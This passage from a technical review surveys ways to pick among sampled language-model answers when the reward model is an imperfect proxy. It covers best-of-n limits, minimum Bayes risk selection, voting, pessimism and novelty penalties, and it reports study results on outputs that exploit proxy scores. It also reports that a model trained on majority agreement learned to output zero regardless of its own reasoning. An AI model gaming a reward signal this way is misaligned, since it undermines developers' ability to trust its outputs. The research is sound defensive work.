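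The rule can also fail when wrong answers score higher on average than correct ones, which happened in 11% of cases. Most of these cases did no harm because the correct answers had the narrower spread, so the rule never stopped early. In 1.4% of cases, the correct answers had both the lower mean and the wider spread, so stopping early could miss a later correct answer that would have outscored the wrong ones. Yano and colleagues suggest stopping only when the two means differ by at least one point, which reduces these cases to 0.4%.

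The scores alone cannot reveal such mistakes, because swapping the labels of the correct and wrong answers would change neither the scores nor the stopping point. The rule depends on the reward model being right on average and on each answer being either right or wrong. Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work.

### A limit based on the proxy's correlation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derive a limit from a single number, the correlation ρ between the proxy score and the true reward across all candidates. They assume that the score is the true reward plus an independent error. The error's standard deviation, as a multiple of the true reward's, is then

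ε = √(1/ρ² − 1).

They warn that selecting a top fraction smaller than about ε can be counterproductive. For ρ = 0.9, the formula gives 48% (they report 49%), so a developer should do little more than discard the worse half. For ρ = 0.99, the smallest safe fraction is 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of ρ = 0.99995.

These figures depend on errors following a power law, which makes very large errors fairly common, and on the true reward having a thinner tail. Under a power law, the larger the error needed to reach a high cut-off, the further the error tends to overshoot it. Bad answers need larger errors than good ones to reach the cut-off, so those that reach it tend to have higher scores than the good ones. Score and true reward therefore become negatively correlated within the selected group, and raising the cut-off further removes good answers first.

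Other error distributions lead to much looser limits. If the errors and the true reward are both normal, the correlation among the selected answers shrinks but never turns negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider the score useful down to a top fraction of roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), which is 12% for ρ = 0.9 and about one answer in 50 billion for ρ = 0.99. If the errors are exponential and the true reward is bounded, stricter selection eventually stops helping but does no harm.

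Even for power-law errors, the rule gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The averages can be calculated exactly, for example, when the true reward is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the error's density falls as 1/x⁴, and the correlation is 0.9.

| Selected fraction | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.50 |
| Top 49% | 0.74 |
| Top 12% | 0.89 |
| Top 1% | 0.77 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.65 |

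The true reward peaks when selecting the top 12%, so the recommended limit of 49% is about four times too cautious here. It gives up more than a third of the possible gain and does worse than selecting the top 1%. Part of the discrepancy comes from an error in the paper, which uses a variance of 1 instead of 1/12 for a true reward spread evenly from 0 to 1.

If the errors depend on the true reward, however, no correlation is high enough to make arbitrarily strict selection safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true reward, but have heavier tails for worse answers. As the selected fraction shrinks, the average true reward of the selected answers falls without limit. A correlation measured on ordinary answers gives no information about those tails, so a developer who relies on it still has to check some of the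 highest-scoring answers.

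## Preferring answers that resemble the others

When nobody can check the highest-scoring answers, the other answers in the pool provide some evidence about them. If 99 answers to a prompt broadly agree and the highest-scoring one is unlike any of them, the reward model may have overrated it.

### Choosing the most central answer

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection favors answers that resemble the others. Goel and Byrne applied it to speech recognition in 2000, and Kumar and Byrne applied it to translation soon afterwards. According to *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022), it was common in the statistical translation systems of that period and had only recently returned in neural ones.

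The main alternative was to look for the single most probable output. But a sentence has many good translations, which divide the probability among themselves, so the most probable wording can be an odd one. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) notes that a model's probabilities do not reliably match what people prefer. MBR selection looks instead for the answer with the lowest expected loss, which statisticians call the Bayes risk. Since nobody knows the right answer, the model's own samples stand in for it:

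1. Draw n answers from the reference distribution.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair.
3. Average each answer's similarity to the others.
4. Return the answer with the highest average.

The result depends on the similarity measure. Translation researchers use BLEU and chrF, which count shared words or characters, and neural metrics such as COMET and BLEURT. For chatbots, a common choice is the cosine similarity of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. If the similarity is 1 when two answers reach the same final result and 0 otherwise, MBR selection returns the most common result, which is known as majority voting or self-consistency.

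*Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, MBR selection approaches the best possible choice at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve the shortfall. The best choice is the one most similar on average to what people would write, as measured by the chosen metric.

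### Adding similarity to the proxy score

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, combined this idea with best-of-n. Their rule returns the answer with the highest

proxy score + β × average similarity to the other answers.

Setting β = 0 gives best-of-n, and a very large β gives MBR selection. Suppose a pool contains three answers that nearly paraphrase one another and one outlier.

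| Answer | Proxy score | Average similarity | Total at β = 0.5 | Total at β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.950 | 1.020 |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.010 | 1.082 |
| Third | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.975 | 1.046 |
| Outlier | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.050 | 1.070 |

The outlier's score is 0.30 higher than the second answer's, but its similarity is 0.52 lower. The outlier therefore wins until β exceeds 0.30/0.52, or about 0.58, after which the second answer wins.

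Whether that is an improvement depends on the outlier. Suppose the outlier is either as good as its score or worthless, and the second answer is worth 0.65. Returning the outlier is then better on average only if such outliers are as good as their scores more than 68% of the time. The rule cannot estimate how often that happens, so a developer has to choose β by testing.

### Why similarity measures distance from the reference distribution

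Jinnai and colleagues prove that the similarity term corresponds to a Wasserstein distance. This is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability, where the work of each move is the amount of probability times the distance it travels. Here the first distribution puts all its probability on one answer, and the second spreads it evenly over the n samples. The only way to turn the first into the second is to move 1/n of the probability to each sample, so the Wasserstein distance is the answer's average distance from the samples. If distance is one minus similarity, the answer with the smallest Wasserstein distance is the one that MBR selection returns.

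A selection rule can return answers close in content to the others and still have a high density ratio. For example, a rule that always returned the most central answer would make that answer far more likely than before. Like any rule that picks one of n draws, the combined rule can multiply an answer's probability by up to n, so the bonus does not improve the worst-case bound on harm that best-of-n already has.

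### Why the KL penalty failed

Jinnai and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, the usual choice in training, and found only a marginal improvement over best-of-n. If a rule returns one particular answer, its KL divergence from the reference distribution is minus the logarithm of that answer's probability. The penalized rule therefore returns the answer with the highest

proxy score + β × log(probability of the answer).

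The probability of a whole answer depends mostly on its length, since every extra word lowers it. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of −0.85 to −0.92 between length and probability on three sets of prompts, but only −0.22 to 0.09 between probability and the gold reward. A penalty on improbable answers thus mainly favours short answers, which are not reliably better. It also treats two sentences that differ only in a contraction as entirely different outputs.

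Another problem is double counting, since the penalty favors likely answers, which already appear more often in the pool. Soft best-of-n avoids this by weighting the sampled answers by their scores alone, which approximates the best KL-penalized distribution.

### What the experiments found

Jinnai and colleagues drew up to 128 answers per prompt from two language models, Mistral 7B and Dolly 3B. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, and from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. Three reward models, SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST, supplied the proxy scores, and the more accurate Eurus 7B served as the gold model. The team chose β using gold scores on 1,000 separate prompts, though ten prompts were enough to beat best-of-n.

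The combined rule beat both best-of-n and MBR selection in most settings. In a further test with smaller reward models, the gains over best-of-n were largest with big pools and poorly trained proxies. The gains vanished when the proxy was trained on 4,000 comparisons without label noise. They also vanished when SHP-Large was the proxy and SHP-XL the gold model, because their scores agree closely.

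Ichihara and colleagues repeated the test with Mistral 7B, pools of 128 and five reward models. They used Eurus to measure win rates against best-of-n, so 50% means no difference. The table shows six of their 15 settings, ordered by the rank correlation between proxy and gold scores.

| Prompts and proxy | Correlation | Random answer | MBR alone | Score plus similarity | KL penalty | Length penalty |
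|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7% | 57.4% | 62.2% | 46.9% | 54.8% |
| Harmlessness, SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3% | 50.7% | 57.1% | 40.4% | 54.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, SHP-Large | 0.29 | 30.3% | 42.8% | 50.2% | 26.4% | 50.3% |
| Helpfulness, OASST | 0.39 | 23.6% | 41.4% | 52.5% | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| Helpfulness, SHP-XL | 0.50 | 15.1% | 33.2% | 50.1% | 13.9% | 50.8% |
| Helpfulness, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.8% | 6.1% | 49.9% | 50.0% | 50.2% |

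The similarity bonus made a large difference only in the first two rows. In the other 13 settings, its win rate was between 49.0% and 52.5%. In the first row, the proxy was so poor that a random answer beat best-of-n more often than not. Much of the gain there came from relying less on the score, although combining the score with similarity still did better than similarity alone. The KL penalty never won more than 50% of the time, and tuning always chose the smallest β available.

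The last column casts some doubt on the role of similarity. The rule there subtracts β divided by the answer's length from the score, which penalizes short answers more. This penalty ignores content, yet the rule matched or beat the similarity bonus in ten of the 15 settings. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) report in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* that MBR selection with embeddings tends to pick longer answers. Some of both rules' gains may therefore come from the gold model scoring longer answers more highly. Neither team asked people to judge the answers.

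### A lottery version and its worst-case guarantee

Ichihara and colleagues also analysed rules that choose an answer at random, with probabilities set to maximize the average proxy score minus β times the distance between the resulting distribution and the reference distribution. The Wasserstein version has a simple solution. It picks a random answer from the pool, then switches to whichever answer has the highest score after subtracting β times its distance from the first pick.

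In the four-answer example, the three paraphrases can lie within 0.07 of one another and 0.80 from the outlier. At β = 0.6, starting from any paraphrase leads to the second answer, while starting from the outlier stays there. The lottery therefore returns the outlier 25% of the time, its share of the pool, whereas the original rule never returns it. As β grows, the lottery becomes a random draw and the original rule becomes MBR selection.

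Both lotteries also maximize the worst-case average true reward if the reward model's errors stay within certain limits. For the KL version, the errors e must satisfy E_ref[exp(e/β)] ≤ 1, so an answer with probability p can be overrated by at most β × log(1/p), which is 6.9β when p is 1 in 1,000. For the Wasserstein version, the errors of any two answers may differ by at most β times the distance between the answers.

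The Wasserstein condition requires near-identical answers to have near-identical errors. Some exploits would violate it, since a stock phrase that fools a reward model may hardly change an answer's meaning. Ichihara and colleagues did not check whether real errors meet either condition. Their proof of the Wasserstein theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which cosine distance does not. For embeddings at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distances between neighbors add up to 0.59, but the distance between the first and last is 1.

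The lotteries did not do well in the experiments. The Wasserstein version was practically equivalent to best-of-n, winning between 49.5% and 51.2% of comparisons with it. The KL version did worse than a random answer in ten of the 15 settings. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the reward models' errors exceeded the theorem's limits, and point to the weak link between probability and quality. A numerical fault seems more likely. At the smallest β they tried, 0.0001, the KL lottery should almost always return the same answer as the ordinary KL penalty, but with RM-Mistral-7B as the proxy, the lottery won 1% to 6% of comparisons and the ordinary penalty won 47% to 50%.

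### The price of comparing every pair

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, from 45 for ten answers to 8,128 for 128. With embeddings, comparing the pairs still takes little time next to generating the answers. Jinnai and colleagues needed 134 seconds to generate 128 answers and two seconds to compare them. The comparison can also be much faster, because an answer's average cosine similarity to the pool can be computed from its own embedding and the pool's average embedding, without comparing every pair.

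The comparisons take a lot of computation when a language model makes them. Wu and colleagues drew 30 answers per prompt and had Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter judge, grade each answer using every other answer as a reference. That takes 870 judgements, compared with 30 for best-of-n with the same judge. Averaged over five Llama models, the selected answers changed the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, as follows.

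| Selection rule | Change from the model's default answer, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Best-of-30 with Prometheus | +1.7 |
| MBR with word overlap | +1.3 |
| MBR with embeddings | −1.4 |
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.6 |

MBR selection with the Prometheus judge gained twice as much as best-of-n, and the gains levelled off at around 20 answers. But the judge does more than measure resemblance, since it also takes the prompt into account and can use the other answer to detect mistakes. Selection with embeddings, which measure only resemblance, gave worse results than no selection. Jinnai and colleagues also used embeddings, though from a different model and only as a bonus.

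Preferring typical answers has another drawback, which a faster algorithm can't fix. On a hard problem, most answers may fail in similar ways while one succeeds, and a similarity bonus then favors the failed answers. Wu and colleagues saw smaller gains on mathematics and coding than on writing, and they suggest that a pool contains fewer good answers when the standard for correctness is high.

### Exploiting the similarity metric

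A similarity metric is itself a proxy, so selecting hard on it can exploit its errors. For example, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection with BLEU inherits BLEU's length bias. The best evidence comes from machine translation, because researchers there have many metrics and established ways for people to mark errors.

In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) used five metrics to select from 256 English-to-German translations. Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score by 8.0 points but lowered BLEU by 0.5. Selecting with BLEURT raised BLEURT by 7.4 and lowered BLEU by 1.4. They conclude that every metric overfits. However, selecting with COMET also improved the four remaining metrics, so overfitting seems to have inflated the gains more than it harmed the translations overall. They warn that larger pools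 make the problem worse, but they fixed the number of candidates at 256 and varied only the number of texts used for comparison. More comparison texts improved the other metrics too.

Human ratings are less favourable. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and had raters mark the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. MBR selection with the metric MetricX cut the average error, as measured by MetricX itself, from 1.58 to 0.66. In the human ratings, however, selecting with any single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding, which builds one translation from the most probable next word at each step. For Chinese to English, the MetricX selections were significantly worse, even though they scored better on other neural metrics. Checking the result with a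 second metric therefore gives little protection if the two share biases.

In one example, a Chinese seller says that an order hasn't shipped yet and can go out that afternoon. MBR selection with MetricX chose a fluent translation in which the item is out of stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because such metrics compare translations with one another without using the source, so a fluent mistake wins if enough samples contain it. Earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR translations. The team attributes those gains to better fluency, which newer models already have.

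Kovacs and colleagues got better results by combining metrics. They ranked the 128 translations by each of several metrics and returned the one with the best average rank. One such combination was significantly better than greedy decoding, presumably because a translation that one metric overrates often scores poorly on another. Soetedjo and colleagues instead tried to reduce the noise in a single metric by keeping only the one to three strongest patterns in its table of pairwise similarities. With BLEURT, this raised the average of the other metrics by up to 0.21 standard deviations, but with BLEU it did not help.

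### When most answers share one error

Even a perfect similarity metric fails if most of the answers are wrong in the same way. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of problems on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. On those problems, extra votes only make the wrong result more certain. The paper also calculates that if the voters' errors have a correlation of γ, the vote is never steadier than one among 1/γ independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are about as steady as ten independent ones.

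Recent evidence suggests that shared errors are common:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
- Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to coincide with reasoning on. Weighting votes by the model's confidence never reliably beat a plain vote in 280 tests.
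- In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting raised one small model's accuracy on hard science questions from 34.2% to 36.9%, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on most of the individual questions.

Stronger models also often give consistent answers when they are wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* cites a test in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Of their errors, 60% were on questions they answered largely consistently however the testers reworded them. Agreement is still evidence of correctness when a model is usually right, but it can't be used to identify when the model is confidently wrong.

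Training on agreement is riskier than selecting for it, because training can change the model's answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model rewarded for matching the majority of its own samples. It learned to give zero as its final answer to unrelated science problems, even when its written reasoning had reached the correct result. Selecting from a fixed model's answers can't create such a false consensus, but it can return one that already exists.

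### Voting among the high scorers

A newer rule, introduced in *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025), combines voting and scoring so that each can correct the other. It is based on the observation that the success of best-of-n often depends on chance. In one test, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of success on about 175 of 500 mathematics problems. If the correct answer is the most likely result of best-of-n, it is better to find that most likely result than to run best-of-n once.

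The rule draws N answers and scores them. It then forms thousands of random subsets of m answers, allowing repeats, and takes the highest scorer from each. It returns the final result that wins the most subsets. m must be much smaller than N, because if they were equal, the overall top scorer would appear in about 63% of the subsets and win all of those, making the rule the same as best-of-n.

In effect, this is a vote in which higher-scoring answers have more weight. With N = 100 and m = 10, the top answer gets 9.6% of the votes. If the two highest scorers are exploits, they get 18% in total and lose to any sound result that gets more than that, whereas best-of-100 would always return one of them. Across five benchmarks, three language models and two reward models, the rule improved on best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations.

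The method needs answers whose final results can be compared, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it doesn't directly apply to essays or open-ended advice. It also fails when many of the answers share a mistake that the reward model overrates, because that mistake then gets both high scores and many votes.

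## Penalizing answers where the score is unreliable

An answer that resembles no other in the pool may be an exploit, but resemblance is only an indirect sign of whether its score is reliable. A more direct approach is to estimate how much evidence the reward model has about an answer and discount a high score when there is little. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this pessimism, which means choosing by a cautious lower estimate of each option's value. If an answer scores 0.9 but its score could be 0.5 too high, its lower estimate is 0.4. An answer that scores 0.8 with a possible error of 0.1 has a lower estimate of 0.7, so it is chosen instead.

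A reward model outputs a score without a margin of error. To avoid estimating one for each answer, Huang and colleagues limit how far selection can shift probability towards any group of answers. They do this because evidence is scarcest for the answers that the reference distribution rarely produces.

### The best result any method can guarantee

Huang and colleagues assume the developer knows only ε², the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary answers. They measure regret, the amount by which average true reward falls short of a comparison policy's. Sriraman and Block measure win rates instead and judge best-of-n more favourably.

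The regret depends on the comparison policy's coverage coefficient C, which is its average density ratio, or 1 + χ². If one answer in ten is correct, a policy that always returns a random correct answer makes each correct answer ten times more likely, so C is 10. A higher C means worse coverage, because the reference distribution rarely produces the answers that the policy would return.

For any selection method and any C of at least 16, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the regret is at least

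¼ × √(C × ε²),

however many answers the method draws. Rare answers barely affect an average, so their scores can be badly wrong while ε² stays small. With C = 25 and ε² = 0.01, for example, the reward model could be wrong by half a point on 4% of answers and perfect on the rest. Drawing more answers does not reveal these errors, because it yields more proxy scores but no true rewards.

### The two costs of best-of-n

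For scores and true rewards between 0 and R, the regret of best-of-n is at most about

R × C/n + √(n × ε²),

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The bound applies once n is somewhat larger than C. The part that shrinks with n is the cost of a pool that may lack a good answer, and the part that grows is the cost of overoptimization. The table shows both for R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01.

| n | Cost of missing good answers | Cost of overoptimization | Total |
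|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The total is lowest when n is near (R × C/ε)^(2/3), which is 100 here. Even at that n, the bound shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), so making the reward model's typical error 1,000 times smaller makes the bound only 100 times smaller, while the lower limit for all methods becomes 1,000 times smaller.

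Huang and colleagues prove that this gap is real. For every n, there is a task with good coverage on which best-of-n has a regret of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The task can differ for each n, so the result shows that knowing C and ε is not enough to choose a good n, but it leaves open whether tuning n on a particular task could do better.

Best-of-n has a much better guarantee if the comparison policy's maximum density ratio, C_max, is also small. The loss from missing good answers then falls to about R × exp(−n/C_max). With C_max = 10 and the same ε, 46 draws bring the total down to about 0.08. This case is common in practice. When every answer is either right or wrong, a policy that picks at random among the right ones multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, so its maximum and average ratios are the same.

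### How InferenceTimePessimism selects an answer

Best-of-n uses a single number, n, to control both how many answers it can consider and how strongly it selects. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm they call InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the distribution with the highest average proxy score minus (β/2) × χ². As with any chi-squared penalty, the ideal density ratio is zero below a cut-off score κ and rises linearly above it:

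w = max(0, (s − κ)/β).

A large β spreads the choice over many answers, and a small β concentrates it on the top scorers. The algorithm first draws n answers and finds the κ at which their weights average 1. If the k highest-scoring answers lie above the cut-off and their scores add up to S, then

κ = (S − n × β)/k.

The algorithm begins by assuming that all the answers are above the cut-off κ, then drops the lowest-scoring ones until κ is below all the remaining scores. For example, if four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and β = 0.2, including all four gives κ = (2.3 − 0.8)/4 = 0.375. The last answer scores below this, so the algorithm drops it. That gives κ = (2.2 − 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.467, which is below the three remaining scores and is therefore correct.

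The algorithm then uses rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. It goes through another n answers, accepting each with probability w/w_max, and returns the first one it accepts. Here w_max = (R − κ)/β is the weight of the highest possible score, which is about 2.67 when R = 1. If fresh answers have the same four scores equally often, the chances are as follows.

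| Proxy score | Weight | Chance of acceptance when drawn | Chance of being the answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.17 | 81% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 63% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 6% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

On average the algorithm accepts one draw in 2.67. The chance that it accepts none of 20 is below 1 in 10,000. If it accepts none, the version in the theorems returns one more random draw, while the version in the experiments uses best-of-n.

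Rejection sampling needs roughly as many draws as the maximum weight. With linear weights and scores between 0 and R, the maximum weight is at most 1 + R/β, which is 6 for β = 0.2 and R = 1. Linear weights therefore need far fewer draws than exponential ones.

Linear and exponential weights differ most on inflated scores. Suppose a pool contains 250 answers at each of the four scores above, plus one exploit that scores 3. Best-of-n always returns the exploit, and soft best-of-n at T = 0.2 returns it 98.8% of the time. Linear weights at β = 0.2 select it only 1.3% of the time. But if the pool holds just one answer at each of the four scores, plus the exploit, the exploit gets all the linear weight. The algorithm guards against exploits only by limiting how much likelier a rare answer can become, and a small pool gives a poor estimate of how rare an answer is.

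### Why the true reward has a floor

By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on errors, the average error of the returned answers is at most √((1 + χ²) × ε²). The square root of a product is never more than the average of its two factors. Taking the factors to be β(1 + χ²) and ε²/β gives, for any selection rule,

average true reward ≥ [average proxy score − (β/2) × χ²] − β/2 − ε²/(2β).

The algorithm maximizes exactly the bracketed expression. Apart from two constants, this expression is a lower estimate of the true reward, which is why Huang and colleagues describe the penalty as pessimism. None of its terms depends on n, so drawing more answers brings the algorithm closer to its target distribution without changing the target.

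Comparing the bracket with its value for another policy bounds the regret against that policy by

√(C × ε²) + β × C/2 + ε²/(2β).

The middle term is the loss from caution, which grows with β, and the last term is the remaining loss from overoptimization, which shrinks with β. Setting β = √(ε²/C) balances them and gives a total of 2√(C × ε²), within a factor of eight of the lower limit for any method. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the regret is at most about 0.06. Getting close to the target distribution then takes more than 300 draws, because n must exceed R/β by a logarithmic factor. The guarantee does not cover smaller pools.

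Huang and colleagues call the algorithm "scaling-monotonic", but the guarantee is only a lower bound on performance. They note that performance that starts above this bound can still fall towards it as n grows.

In the worked example with exploits in the top 2%, ε² is about 0.0196, and a very large pool gives these results.

| β | Average proxy percentile | Chance of an exploit | Average true reward |
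|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.789 | 6.2% | 0.728 |
| 0.056 | 0.888 | 11.6% | 0.774 |
| 0.01 | 0.953 | 26.3% | 0.693 |
| 0.001 | 0.985 | 69.4% | 0.297 |

The best β yields a true reward of 0.774, compared with 0.744 for best-of-7 and 0.80 for a random pick from the top fifth. A β that is too small still leads to overoptimization, but the developer can use the inequality to choose β without knowing where the exploits are. The guaranteed true reward is highest, at 0.61, when β ≈ 0.076. The actual true reward at that β is 0.771, close to the best β's 0.774. This method requires only the proxy scores and an estimate of ε², though estimating ε² requires true rewards for a sample of ordinary answers.

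### Results on mathematics and science questions

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K, on 512 problems from the harder MATH collection, and on college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and repeatedly drew smaller pools from them. The table shows the relative change in GSM8K accuracy, compared with a single random answer, for two of the answering models with a budget of 8,192 answers. The reward models are listed from smallest to largest.

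| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-8192 | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral 7B, best-of-8192 | Mistral 7B, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weak OASST reward model, best-of-8192 was worse than no selection, while pessimism avoided this harm but was little better than no selection. With stronger reward models, pessimism and best-of-n were usually close, though best-of-n was sometimes clearly better. The same pattern holds across all 44 combinations of task, answering model and reward model. Pessimism led in 20 of the 22 combinations with the two smaller reward models and tied in one, and best-of-n led in 14 of the 22 with the two larger ones. Many of these differences are smaller than the margin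 of error.

The comparison favours pessimism, because the tables report its results at the best β while best-of-n had to use all 8,192 answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that best-of-n performs about as well when n is well chosen. They attribute this to the tasks, where every answer is either right or wrong, which makes the maximum and average density ratios equal. They expect a larger advantage where quality varies more finely, as in grading whole proofs, but did not test this. A small trial on 128 general instructions from AlpacaEval was too noisy to distinguish the methods.

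The losses with ArmoRM show that pessimism can reduce accuracy when the score is good. On a sample GSM8K question, ArmoRM scored at least one correct answer above every wrong answer. Best-of-n is then correct every time if the pool is large enough, and giving any weight to lower-scoring answers, as pessimism does, can only reduce accuracy.

Tuning β was also easier than tuning n, though still necessary. With Mistral 7B, a fairly wide range of β values reduced overoptimization, but avoiding it entirely usually required choosing β carefully.

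### Caution: a penalty for unfamiliar answers

InferenceTimePessimism gives two answers with the same score the same weight, even if one is ordinary and the other bizarre. *From Curiosity to Caution* argues that this makes the method too conservative, because it holds back unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Its alternative, caution, subtracts a separate penalty from each answer's score.

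The idea reverses a technique for exploration. In random network distillation, a learning agent trains one network to predict the output of another. Its predictions are poor in situations unlike those it has seen, so designers reward the agent for large prediction errors to make it explore. Caution penalizes large errors instead:

1. Take a fixed reward model and record its internal features, the numbers it computes in its tenth layer, for each training answer.
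2. Train a smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce those features from the text. The training data are up to 5,000 of the base model's own answers to GSM8K training questions, with no labels of quality.
3. For each new candidate, use the squared difference between the predicted and actual features as the penalty.
4. Rescale scores and penalties to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, combine them with a chosen weight, and return the answer with the highest total.

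Computing the penalty takes about as much computation as computing the score. The tests used an OASST reward model, with the same Llama model and three tasks used to test plain best-of-n. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K questions, so the other two tasks test whether the penalty works on material the predictor wasn't trained on.

| Task | Score alone, best n | Score alone, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 | Score and penalty, n = 512 |
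|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined rule at n = 512 beats a perfectly tuned best-of-n by almost two points. The headline gain of 15.5% is larger because it is a relative figure and compares the combined rule at its best n with the score alone at n = 512. On the other two tasks, the penalty works better alone. The reward model does so badly on BIG-Bench Hard that including its score halves the accuracy.

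A rule that uses only the penalty returns the most familiar-looking answer, and part of its success may come from formatting. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final number after a particular marker, and *From Curiosity to Caution* notes that many answers contained the right number without following the format. The penalty filters those out. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and adding the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. Better formatting is useful, but a simple check could also achieve it, and the experiments do not separate gains in formatting from any gains in reasoning.

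When the predictor learned to match the features of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's, GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features. Full-sized predictors reproduced the features with about half the error of the small ones but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well.

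Performance also depended on the weight given to the penalty. In the GSM8K test, a weight of 0 meant using only the score, and a weight of 1 meant using only the penalty.

| Weight on the penalty | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at n = 512 | 71.2% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 79.8% |

The appendix gives the weight in the main experiments as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. The main GSM8K result of 81.1% fits only 0.8.

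*From Curiosity to Caution* supports the method with a theorem for an idealized case in which an answer is a list of normally distributed features and the true reward depends on only some of them. The reward model weighs the relevant features correctly but also responds to the irrelevant ones. If the irrelevant part of the score varies k times as much as the true reward, best-of-n achieves 1/√(1 + k²) of the highest possible gain, or 71% for k = 1. With a suitable penalty on the irrelevant features, the fraction approaches 100% as n grows.

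This setting leaves out the problem the method is meant to solve, because the true reward of best-of-n never falls and only rises more slowly than it could. The theorem also assumes that the predictor's training answers contain no irrelevant features, but in the experiments those answers came from the same model as the candidates. If 2% of that model's answers are exploits, 5,000 training answers include about 100 of them, and the predictor may learn to treat exploits as familiar.

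Caution also lacks the floor that InferenceTimePessimism has. It selects one answer from n draws, so it can make a rare answer up to n times as likely if the predictor happens to rate that answer as familiar. It can also reject a correct answer because the solution is original.

### Disagreement among several reward models

An earlier form of pessimism scores each answer with several reward models and discounts a high average when the models disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, combined the scores of five models at a time, using rules that included the plain average, the average minus the standard deviation, and the lowest score. In some groups, the models shared the same initial training on general text and differed only in the later training on human preferences, while in others the initial training differed too.

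In best-of-n on a summarization task, single reward models averaged a win rate of 85.3% against the unselected summaries, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five models with the same initial training raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five whose initial training differed raised it to 90%. More pessimistic rules added little, since the plain average was usually at or near the top, and taking the lowest score was worse overall.

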